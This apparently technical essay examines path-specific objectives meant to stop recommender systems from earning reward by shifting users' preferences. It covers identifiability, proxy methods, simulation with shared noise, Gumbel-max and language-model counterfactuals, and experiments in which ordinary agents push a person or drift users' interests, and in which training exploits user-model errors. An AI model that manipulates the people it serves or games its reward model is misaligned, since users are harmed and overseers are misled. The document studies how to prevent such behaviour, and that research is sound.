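In the last row, the network's prediction, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, is exactly right even though its belief about the user is wrong. The validation loss therefore shows when the developer has assumed too much randomness, but may not show when the developer has assumed too little.

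A careful user whose preference switches at random, and is for politics three quarters of the time, would produce exactly the same sequences of choices as a careless user whose preference never changes. A designer who wants to know whether a feed changed someone's preferences needs to distinguish these two users, but the loss can't do so, even with a longer log.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences may lead to the same choices. They did not find this a problem in their experiments, and attribute that to restricting the network's output to a combination of a few bell-shaped curves on a circle. Each point on the circle represents what a user likes but not how strongly, which removes another ambiguity. If strength could vary, a user with strong preferences and a low β would make the same choices as one with weak preferences and a high β. These restrictions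 suited the simulated users, but choices alone can't establish that they suit real people.

### Learning how past items affect ratings

With simpler dynamics, it is possible to prove what the data determine. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, study systems in which each measurement also changes the thing being measured. One of their examples is a person whose preferences shift in response to recommendations. If z is the user's preferences, a is a list of numbers describing the recommended item, and r is the user's rating of it, the model is:

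```
z_{t+1}  =  M z_t + B a_t + noise
r_t      =  a_tᵀ C z_t + noise
```

The matrices M, B and C are unknown. M describes how preferences persist, B how items change them, and C how well each kind of item suits each kind of preference. The second equation is again an assumed choice model, but its coefficients come from the data.

Sattar and colleagues avoid having to observe z by writing each rating in terms of earlier items. On average:

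```
r_t  =  a_tᵀ K₁ a_{t−1}  +  a_tᵀ K₂ a_{t−2}  +  ...        where  K_i = C M^{i−1} B
```

The matrix K₁ describes how yesterday's item affects the rating of today's, K₂ how the item from the day before yesterday affects it, and so on. Ordinary least-squares regression can estimate these matrices from the items and ratings. If the items vary enough, the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length of the log.

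The data do not determine M, B and C uniquely, because we could measure preferences on different scales, adjust all three matrices to match, and get the same ratings. This ambiguity does not affect a path-specific objective. To find how a user with baseline preferences would rate a new item, we replace a_t with the new item and a_{t−1}, a_{t−2} and so on with the default's items. This calculation uses only the K matrices, which the data do determine. It is this simple because the model is linear and users never leave. If return visits affected both preferences and ratings, the recanting witness problem would arise again.

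The assumptions are strong. The effects of both an item and a user's initial tastes must fade with time. This fits poorly with the experiment on X, where switching the algorithm off did not reverse the earlier change in people's political views. The items must also vary widely, which is guaranteed when they are chosen at random, but a recommender that keeps showing people what they liked before would provide much less information.

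The regression can also have far more coefficients than one person's ratings could determine. With 50 topics and a memory of 30 items, it has 50 × 50 × 30 = 75,000 coefficients. A developer would therefore have to combine data from many users and assume that their preferences all respond to items in the same way.

*Probabilistic Formulations for System Identification of Linear Dynamics with Bilinear Observation Models* (2025) studies a slightly more general model, in which an item can also affect its own rating directly, for instance by being unusually well made. A tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, presents changing preferences as an example of this class of models. It explains that when an action also affects what the next measurement reveals, a controller can no longer estimate the hidden state first and then act as though the estimate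 were exact, as it can in simpler linear systems. For example, a recommender that never shows anyone politics cannot learn who is interested in it.

### Separating stable tastes from changeable ones

Some recommenders divide a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with circumstances such as time or place. Designers might hope to use this split to separate a person's own tastes from those a feed produced. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction logs do not determine the split unless the developer restricts the model.

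Suppose a model has one number for a user's stable interest in cooking and another for a seasonal interest. We can add some of the seasonal number to the stable one and change the rest of the model to compensate. The new model predicts the same interactions, but its "stable" interest now varies with the season. Wang and colleagues call this *preference entanglement* and prove that it persists at every sample size.

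They address it by restricting the model so that recorded facts about the user determine the distribution of circumstances through a specified family of formulas, and circumstances affect preferences through polynomials. If these restrictions are correct and users vary enough, the data determine the changeable part of preferences, except for the order and scale of its components. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly check whether a model meets their identifiability requirement, because it concerns unknown population distributions.

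On three datasets, their recommender ranked items better than thirteen other recommenders did, by all twelve measures of performance under changed conditions. This is evidence that the restrictions help predict what people will choose. It is weaker evidence that the split is correct, since a model with a different split could make identical predictions. The model also has no term for past recommendations, so a designer would have to add one before using it to estimate a feed's influence.

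### Proxies for hidden causes

Hidden causes create a different problem from hidden preferences. A hidden trait that affects both interest in a topic and return visits can prevent identification even in a single step, as explained earlier. *Proximal* methods address this using observed proxies for the trait. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) traces one common version, based on *bridge equations*, to work by Miao and colleagues in 2018.

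Suppose curious people are more likely to see the candidate feed and also more likely to click. The site doesn't record curiosity, but it knows how many topics each person follows and whether they signed up through a newsletter. Among people who saw the candidate, the log shows:

| | Share who follow many topics | Clicks per user |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up through the newsletter | 60% | 0.5 |
| Signed up another way | 40% | 0.3 |

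The analyst looks for two scores, one for people who follow many topics (m) and one for everyone else (n), that reproduce the clicks in both rows:

```
0.6 · m + 0.4 · n  =  0.5
0.4 · m + 0.6 · n  =  0.3        so  m = 0.9  and  n = −0.1
```

If the proxies are suitable, these scores have the correct average among curious people and among incurious people, even though the analyst can't tell which people are curious. The scores don't predict individual behaviour, since a score can be −0.1 but a number of clicks can't be negative. If half of all users follow many topics, showing everyone the candidate would produce 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 clicks per user.

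Suitable proxies are hard to find on a recommender platform. The two proxies can be related only through curiosity and other recorded characteristics. The sign-up route must not affect clicks in any other way, and the feed must not affect how many topics people follow, which rules out most of what a platform records after it starts making recommendations. The proxies must also carry enough information about curiosity. If curiosity had five levels, a yes-or-no proxy would not be enough.

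Two recent papers apply this method to path-specific effects. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* allows a hidden trait to affect the treatment, the witness, the mediator and the outcome. Its main example is the effect of prenatal care on premature birth through pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Smoking is the witness, and unrecorded experiences of violence or racism may affect all four of these variables. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* deals with an unrecorded witness, as a reader's trust in a news site might be.

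Both titles suggest that the methods might solve the problem of the unknown p. We can check by writing the quantities they identify in the notation of the news-feed example, with S for return and Z for preferences:

```
Proximal Path-Specific Inference:     R( S(1), Z(0, S(1)) )
Hidden Recanting Witnesses:           R( S(0), Z(1, S(0)) )
objective with both arrows cut:       R( S(1), Z(0, S(0)) )
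```

The first two quantities each use the witness's value under only one feed, so neither requires the joint distribution of a person's two responses. The paper on hidden witnesses emphasises that both appearances of the witness stand for the same value in the same person. The third line requires the person's return under both feeds, which proxies for a hidden trait do not provide.

The first line is the single-cut quantity from the section on substitutes, which equals 0.48 in the running example. A designer who has accepted that quantity, and the incentive it leaves in place, could use proximal methods to estimate it despite a hidden trait that affects both interest and return. Both papers still assume cross-world independence. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* assumes it only among people with the same hidden trait and recorded characteristics, which is more believable but still impossible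 to test.

Proxies might also reduce the need to assume a choice model. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) shows that three proxies can be enough to recover the distribution of an unobserved outcome, even if the proxies are biased. A developer might use clicks, reading time and a survey answer as proxies for interest in a topic. The developer would have to defend the assumption that these measures are related only through interest, but a prominent position in the feed could easily increase both clicks and reading time.

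## Computing the path-specific reward in simulation

With a user model, a developer can put the same simulated person through two different feeds, which no experiment allows. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective this way. The calculation is the same whether the developer learned the model from logs or wrote it by hand.

### The procedure

These steps score a candidate item over 30 days and use the score to train a recommender:

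1. Copy the user's current preferences and robust state. Draw every random number the user could need over the 30 days, and label each one with its variable and day.
2. Run the baseline policy from this starting point. Store the user's preferences on each day and discard everything else.
3. Return to the starting point and show the candidate item, then let the current policy choose the later items. Use the same random numbers, but on each day replace the user's preferences with the stored ones.
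4. Add up the rewards from this run.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new random numbers, and average the totals.
6. Score the other candidates in the same way, and adjust the policy towards the items with the highest scores. Keep the baseline policy unchanged, and start again.

In step 3, everything that depends on preferences has to use the stored ones. This includes clicks, return visits and the policy's later choices. If the simulator used the stored preferences for clicks but the new ones for return visits, the recommender could still increase its reward by changing users' tastes in ways that bring them back.

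We can follow one user through the news-feed example. The random number for return, e_S, is 0.5, and so is the one for liking the topic, e_Z. A user returns, or likes the topic, if the number is below the relevant rate:

```
Baseline run:    return rate 0.4               -> stays away
                 liking rate 0.2 (stayed away) -> does not like the topic    store Z = 0
Candidate run:   return rate 0.6               -> returns
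                 liking rate 0.9 (returned)    -> would like the topic       replace with Z = 0
Reward:          1 × 0 = 0
```

An ordinary simulation would credit the recommender with a click for this user, but the path-specific score gives it no credit, since the user likes the topic only because of the promotion.

The developer can use one baseline run for every candidate item, since the stored preferences do not depend on the item. But if the baseline restarts from the user's current preferences each day, the developer needs a new run for each day's decision. Over a fixed period of 30 days, these runs total 30 + 29 + ... + 1 = 465 simulated days, compared with 30 for a baseline that starts once, when the user arrives.

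Scoring the candidate and the default on the same simulated users also saves time. If the promotion drives nobody away, about 400 users are enough to estimate the effect of +0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. If the developer used different users for the two scores, each score would need about 4,500.

### Shared and separate random numbers

The trial in the running example could not determine p, the share of users who would return under both feeds. A simulator always has a value for p, because its code specifies how each random number leads to a return under each feed. The developer sets that value by writing the code, perhaps without ever having thought about p.

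Three simulators show how much this matters. All of them use the trial's figures for return and liking:

| How the simulator decides who returns | Candidate | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per user; low numbers return under both feeds | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.04 |
| One number per user; low numbers return under the default, high numbers under the candidate | 0.12 | 0.32 | −0.20 |
| A new number for each run | 0.264 | 0.176 | +0.088 |

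The first simulator produces the steady population from earlier, and the second produces the swapped population. The third breaks the link between a user's returns in the two runs, so it computes the randomised-draw quantity instead of the original objective.

All three simulators reproduce the trial's results for each feed, so all three would pass a comparison with the trial. Farquhar and colleagues are right that the objective is identifiable in simulation, but the value computed there applies to real users only if the simulator's rule for p does too.

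A developer can detect the use of separate random numbers by scoring the default as the candidate. Both runs should then be identical, and the score should equal the default's ordinary reward of 0.32. If the score is 0.176, the runs are not sharing their random numbers. This check would not detect the reversed rule.

Giving both runs the same random seed may not be enough. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, and the simulator takes the next one each time it needs a random number. If the user returns on Monday in only one run, that run uses extra numbers to choose posts. By Tuesday, the two runs would be using different numbers for the same event, and the simulator would gradually move from the first row of the table towards the third. The labels in step 1 prevent this mismatch.

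### The Gumbel-max model

The threshold rule is natural when a user either returns or stays away. It is less natural when there are several outcomes in no particular order, such as the topic a user turns to next. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show the problem with four states:

| State | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
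|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A simulator can pick a state by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into four segments of these lengths and drawing one number. Suppose the number lands in the segment for state 2. Under the alternative action, the same number gives state 3 if the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and state 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. No data could distinguish the two orders, because both give the right probabilities for each action.

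The first answer is odd, since the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability, the condition introduced in the section on bounds, rules it out. Oberst and Sontag propose a mechanism that always satisfies this condition:

```
outcome  =  the state j with the largest value of   log P(j | action) + g_j

g_j      =  −log( −log u_j ),   with each u_j drawn evenly between 0 and 1
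```

The g values are called Gumbel noise. Each state gets its own value, and the simulator keeps these values when it changes the action. A different state can then be selected only if its probability has risen relative to that of the state originally selected. With more than two possible states, the mechanism does not depend on the order in which the developer lists them.

Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. In the news-feed example, the Gumbel-max model therefore behaves like the first simulator in the table, and the effect is +0.04. A developer who chooses this model because it is standard has assumed that the promotion drives nobody away.

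With more outcomes, the model adds assumptions beyond counterfactual stability. In the four-state example, it keeps about 77% of the people who were in state 2 and moves the rest to state 4. Another mechanism could keep all of them in state 2 and move everyone from state 1 to state 4, along with just enough people from state 3 to match every probability in the table. This mechanism also satisfies counterfactual stability.

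Stability may be the wrong condition. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment that raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 20%. We might know from medicine that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. But stability would still allow a patient who had a middling outcome without treatment to have had a bad one with it, because the bad outcome has become more likely relative to the middling one. Similarly, a simulator of weekly visits might assign some people fewer visits under a feed that a designer believes never makes anyone visit less. The threshold rule with outcomes in their natural order would avoid this.

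The choice of mechanism affects which patients appear to benefit from a new policy, but not the average reward over all patients. Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual rewards of individual cases, averaged over all cases, equal the policy's ordinary expected reward. A path-specific objective can still depend on the mechanism after averaging, as it does in the three simulators, because it combines variables from two worlds before the average is taken.

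Looking at individual cases can still reveal mistakes in a simulator. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a treatment policy from a model that left out glucose and diabetes. Two standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the original one, although it was much worse. Averaging the counterfactual outcomes overestimated the policy just as much. But according to the model, about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. For one such patient, the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A recommender's developer could similarly compare a simulated user's two histories and check whether the same person could plausibly have had both.

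A developer can calculate a range of values instead of choosing one mechanism. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) warn in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* that fixing a Gumbel-max model may lead to invalid conclusions. Their ranges cover many possible mechanisms and also allow for error in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such ranges are often very wide without further assumptions, and that the uncertainty compounds over several steps. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity, which means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual world.

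In the news-feed example, this second condition means that users who return under the default must be at least as likely as other users to return under the candidate. At least 60% of those who return under the default would then also return under the candidate, so p is at least 0.24. With shared random numbers and independent noise terms, the effect lies between −0.056 and +0.04. The condition excludes the swapped population, but the effect could still be negative or positive. Adding the stability assumption makes the effect exactly +0.04, so the case for promoting the topic would depend on that assumption.

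### Counterfactuals for language models

A developer might use a language model to play the user, especially when the system is a chat assistant. The procedure then requires knowing what the same simulated user would have written after a different message. The next section discusses the separate problem of whether such a model behaves like a real person.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a developer edits the conversation and runs the model again, the sampler draws new random numbers, so the reply can change even if the edit has no effect. Using separate random numbers for the baseline and candidate runs causes the same problem.

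Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve it by reusing the noise of a Gumbel-max sampler. Using the same seed is not enough when the edited input has a different length, so they store the state of the random number generator at every token. In one example, a model wrote a story about a captain called Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the opening stayed the same apart from the name, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love while Lyra ended up alone. Since the noise was the same, the change of name must have caused the difference.

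Chatzi and colleagues also tested 4,000 edited replies from two models with about eight billion parameters each. Reusing the noise gave text closer to the original than drawing new noise did. This confirms that the method works as intended, but similarity to the original does not show that the counterfactual is correct. They acknowledge that other samplers could produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. In simulation, the developer chooses the sampler, but no one controls how a real user's responses to two feeds are related.

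The developer often has only the text, not the noise that produced it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that could have produced the observed text, then uses them to generate the counterfactual. Many sets of values would fit, so the result is one of several possible counterfactuals.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that both methods preserve the chosen token rather than its meaning. Suppose a model playing an adventure game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in that scene option 2 is to confront the animal. A token-level method makes the token "2" more likely because the model chose it before, and so predicts that a model that hid from the bear would confront the lion.

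Their alternative is to carry over the meaning of the action. A developer first chooses an abstraction, such as whether an action is cautious, and then follows three steps:

1. Label the observed action, and infer noise values that could have produced this label.
2. Use this noise to predict the label in the new situation.
3. Choose among the model's possible actions in the new situation, favouring those that fit the predicted label.

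The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works without access to the model's internals. Pona and colleagues tested it on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an early language model, after altering the model's internal representations so that biographies of men resembled those of women. The alteration was not supposed to affect anyone's profession. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases under the token-level method and 4% under the abstract method. In another test, which changed one token in the prompt of a Reddit comment, the most probable emotion changed in 32% of cases under the token-level method and 2% under the abstract method.

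These figures favour the abstract method partly because it was told to preserve profession or emotion, which is what the test measured. When another language model chose the categories, the figures for emotion were closer, at 54% and 27%. No experiment could provide the true counterfactual for comparison. The objection is still convincing, and it applies to simulated users. If the second post in the default feed is about local news and the second post in the candidate feed is about celebrities, a user who chose "2" in the first feed has not shown any interest in celebrities.

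For a path-specific objective, the developer would have to decide what stays the same about a user across the two runs, perhaps how readily the user returns or how carefully they read. This choice of abstraction fixes part of the coupling, so it belongs in the written specification along with the baseline and the delicate variables.

Language models also make step 3 of the procedure harder, because the user's preferences may be spread across the whole conversation instead of stored in a variable that the developer can overwrite, as in an ordinary simulator. A developer could keep a written profile of the user's tastes and insert the baseline version into the candidate run. But if the model can still read the posts from the candidate feed, those posts can influence its choices directly, and the path that the developer meant to cut remains open.

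### The ice-cream experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulated environments. One is the ice-cream example from the section on baselines, where the delicate state is the position of the person whom the agent can push into the river. The full payoffs are:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, then the task ends | Reward 1, then the task ends |
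| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the task ends |
| Push the person | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The baseline here is a fixed state, so the simulator only has to store the fact that the person is on the path.

To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for each push. None of the agents received this reward in training:

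| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a random action one time in ten | Takes the long path unless it has already pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty for pushing would have worked well in such a simple setting. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set. The experiment shows that the calculation removes the incentive it is meant to remove, in a setting where the result is easy to check.

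### The content recommender

The other environment comes from Krueger and colleagues and has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulator draws users at random, choosing loyal types more often. The recommender shows each user a type of article and receives a reward of 1 for a click. A click makes that type of user more loyal, and seeing an article makes users more interested in articles of that type. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust.

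They trained a population of recommenders for 2,000 steps. Each recommender learned by gradient descent, and every ten steps the best ones replaced the worst. Only this selection used the path-specific score. Instead of ranking recommenders by their success with users' current interests, it asked how well they would have done with the baseline interests:

| Baseline | Interests used for scoring |
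|---|---|
| Fixed state | Those recorded at the start |
| State baseline | Those produced by a rule that slightly strengthens each user's favourite interest at every step |
| Policy baseline | Those produced by simulating random recommendations |

Only the policy baseline needs a second simulated history, so shared random numbers are relevant only there. The other two baselines calculate interests directly.

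Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommenders remained about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time, but the simulator was small, and a realistic user model with a long horizon could add far more.

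Context swapping, the older method of moving recommenders between groups of users, looked better at first because it slowed learning. Later, it made the recommenders more accurate and produced more drift.

None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulator that makes them like it even more. The drift under random recommendations had the same cause, since every article a user saw increased their interest in its type.

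The experimenters had written these dynamics themselves. At each step, the simulator adds 0.003 to the user's interest in the type of article shown, then rescales the user's interests to keep their overall strength the same. Krueger and colleagues based this on evidence that people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. They say the shift in users happens "by construction" and call the environment an "extremely crude representation of reality". Their own results kept the same general pattern only if all user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

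The simulator does not model boredom. A real reader who sees ten articles about the same election may want fewer of them, and the drift could then slow down or reverse. Both the drift that Farquhar and colleagues measured and the amount their objective prevented depend on the simulator's rule for how preferences change, which was not derived from real users.

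## How errors in the user model change the result

Even if a developer estimates how preferences change from logs instead of making up a rule, the estimate can be wrong. Developers can correct ordinary click predictions after launch by comparing them with actual clicks, but they can't correct the path-specific objective this way, because it scores the behavior of an uninfluenced user, which is never observed.

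### Where the errors come from

A wrong choice model does not always increase the error on choices held out from training. When it doesn't, the developer needs another measure of preference, such as a survey.

Even picking a reasonable choice model is hard. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) simulated two years of film choices by 2,461 people using 14 choice models, then compared the results with the films those people actually rated. No choice model gave the best match on genres for more than 26% of users. For three of the five recommendation algorithms tested, the same choice model was best at picking films that people rated in the same month, but it also most often gave the worst match on genres. The path-specific objective needs people's tastes, and a developer who validated this model on individual picks would have adopted a poor description of them.

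Ungruh and colleagues assigned each person the choice model that suited them best, which slightly improved the average genre match for three of four algorithms. They selected each person's model using the same viewing records they tested it on, so even this small gain may be overstated. The records come from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, so they describe people whom a recommender may already have influenced.

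Wrong dynamics cause errors that grow with the forecast horizon. Suppose interest in a topic fades by 2% a day without exposure, but the model assumes 1%. Tomorrow's forecast is off by one percentage point. After 30 days, 55% of the interest remains, but the model predicts 74%. Ordinary validation can hide this error because the model usually predicts one choice at a time from everything the user did beforehand, so each real choice partly corrects its estimate. The baseline run has no real choices to correct it. A developer can expose the error by forecasting a whole month using only the user's history before that month.

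If an earlier recommender influenced the logged users, the user model may accurately describe influenced users instead of the uninfluenced users it is meant to represent. It will still predict held-out choices well, because the people who made those choices had the same exposure. The developer can detect the error only by comparing the model's predictions with the choices of people who had not used the earlier recommender, such as new users or a long-running holdout group.

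A new recommender may also create histories that no logged user had. If the old feed never showed ten posts in a row on one topic, the logs contain no evidence about how people respond to that, and the model has to extrapolate. Two models that fit the logs equally well can then make very different forecasts, and this disagreement is a useful sign that the forecasts depend on extrapolation. The baseline run has the same problem if the site has never used the baseline feed.

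Training adds to the problem because it favors whatever the model scores highly, including items that the model overrates. Suppose a recommender chooses among 100 items, each with a true effect of −0.056. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the 100 will typically be about +0.04. The recommender chooses that item, and the developer sees a positive score although every item is worse than the default. With 1,000 items, the highest estimate would be about +0.07. A developer can detect this kind of error by testing the trained recommender in a different simulator or with real people, where its score will have risen less than in the training simulator.

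### A wrong liking rate in the running example

Let q be the share of users who like the topic among those who return under the default, and r the share among those who stay away. Their true values are 0.8 and 0.2. As before, p is the share of all users who would return under both feeds. With independent noise terms, the effect of promoting the topic is:

```
effect  =  r · (0.6 − p)  −  q · (0.4 − p)

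independent responses (p = 0.24):   0.36 · r  −  0.16 · q   =  −0.056
monotonicity (p = 0.4):             0.2 · r                 =  +0.04
```

The first term counts clicks from users whom the promotion attracts, and the second counts clicks lost from users whom it drives away.

Suppose an earlier recommender promoted the topic for a year before the developer collected the logs. Half the users who stay away this week still like the topic because of what they saw last year, so the developer sets r to 0.5. With independent responses, the effect becomes 0.18 − 0.128 = +0.052, and the system promotes a topic that it should not promote. Any r above about 0.36 would have the same result. The earlier recommender would probably have raised q as well, but even with q at 0.9 the effect would be +0.036.

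Under monotonicity, the same mistake raises the estimated effect from +0.04 to +0.10. The sign is still right, but the benefit looks two and a half times as large as it is. An error in q would not change the estimated effect here. The promotion keeps everyone who would have returned anyway, so these users add the same number of clicks to the candidate's objective and to the default's, and the error cancels. An error in r changes the estimated effect because the users it concerns return only under the candidate.

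Whether 0.5 is an error depends on the baseline in the written specification. If the baseline starts today, these users like the topic, so 0.5 is correct. If it starts on the day each user joined, 0.5 includes a year of influence that the objective was supposed to leave out.

Other errors in the model can change the result by similar amounts:

| Source of error | What the model assumes | Effect with independent responses | Effect under monotonicity |
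|---|---|---|---|
| None | r = 0.2 and q = 0.8 | −0.056 | +0.04 |
| Logs from influenced users | r = 0.5 | +0.052 | +0.10 |
| Wrong dynamics | Visits do not change tastes, so r = q = 0.8 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Wrong choice model | q = 0.9, but one in nine interested users misses the posts under the default | −0.032 | +0.08 |
| Candidate unlike the logged feeds | 80% of users return under the candidate | +0.032 | +0.08 |

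The wrong choice model changes the result even under monotonicity. It raises q but also assumes that some interested users do not click under the default, so the default's value stays at 0.32 and the error no longer cancels.

Only the error in the last row would show up in the click data. The site would discover it by showing the candidate to some users and counting how many came back. The models in the other rows predict the same number of clicks per user as the correct model, 0.32 under the default and 0.54 under the candidate. Users who stay away do not click, so no amount of click data can correct a wrong value of r.

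### Estimated scores and true ones

Carroll and colleagues could measure this kind of error because they had both the true rules of their simulated users and a model learned from those users' choices. They first trained and scored recommenders using the true rules. The "penalised" recommenders use the combined objective described earlier, and the last column adds up its three terms:

| Recommender | Engagement | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
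|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A real developer would not have the true rules. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned model, and used that model to estimate the scores of all four long-horizon recommenders. Each cell below gives the true score followed by the estimate:

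| Long-horizon recommender | Engagement | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on true users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Ordinary, trained on the model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Penalised, trained on the model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

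The worst errors are in the natural-preferences scores of the two ordinary recommenders, which have the wrong sign. These recommenders change users the most, so the model was least accurate for the systems a developer most needed to be warned about. Both scores were off by more than 3, while the largest error for a penalised recommender on the same measure was 0.69.

One explanation is that the model underestimated how far the ordinary recommenders would move people. Simulated users would then keep choosing items close to their natural preferences, which would make the natural-preferences score too high. This would also explain why the model missed so much of the engagement of the recommender trained on true users, since that recommender gained engagement by moving people to preferences that were easier to serve. The logs may be part of the cause, because the logged recommender drew its slates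 at random. Long runs of similar slates must have been rare in the logs, while a recommender that pushes everyone towards one region probably shows many of them.

Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the relative order of the recommenders. This is true of the comparison they emphasise, between ordinary and penalised recommenders. Both penalised recommenders rank above both ordinary ones by the sum, whether we use true scores or estimates. A developer who only wanted to know whether to use the penalty would have made the right decision from the estimates.

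The full order changes, however. The penalised recommender trained on true users has a higher true score than the one trained on the model (16.05 to 15.52), but a lower estimated score (14.87 to 15.15). The standard errors are all below 0.1, so chance variation between simulated users does not easily explain the swap, although another training run might give a different result. The order by engagement changes even more, with the ordinary recommender trained on true users falling from first place to third.

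The estimates also understate the penalty's benefit. Among recommenders trained on true users, the penalty raised the true sum by 9.72 but the estimated sum by only 5.96. A developer weighing the penalty against lost engagement could therefore decide against it by mistake.

Training may also have exploited the model's errors. The model's estimate was too high by 3.81 for the ordinary recommender trained on it and by 2.58 for the one trained on true users. For the penalised recommenders, the estimate was too low by 0.37 and 1.18 respectively. In both pairs, the estimate was more favourable to the recommender trained on the model, by 1.23 and 0.81. Exploitation would produce this pattern and would also explain the swap, but two pairs are weak evidence.

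Training on the user model instead of true users lowered the true sum by 0.53 for the penalised recommender and by 2.97 for the ordinary one. Perhaps the penalty kept users close to preferences that were common in the logs, where the model was more accurate. If so, a path-specific objective may not limit the damage from model errors in the same way, because it does not penalise how far the real user's preferences move.

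### Language models compared with people

With real users, researchers can only compare behaviour. In most of the recent comparisons, they test whether a language model can simulate the user of an AI assistant.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. An index out of 100 combined the agent's success rate, the customers' ratings and four aspects of behaviour. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

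The simulated customers were generally easier to serve. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

One of the ratings, the customer's willingness to use the agent again, is close to a return rate. GPT-5.1 rated it 0.83 points higher than people did for the same conversations, on a scale with at most five options. A developer who estimated return rates from such ratings could easily make the error in the last row of the running example's table, where the model predicts that 80% of users return instead of 60%.

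Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small experiment with one model, so another prompt might work.

An average can also hide errors about particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated users led to underestimates of the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimates on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching the language model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage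 points.

People also approach tasks differently from simulated users. In Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, 146 people and simulated users asked AI assistants for help with travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The conditions differed somewhat, since people talked to assistants from several companies and the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

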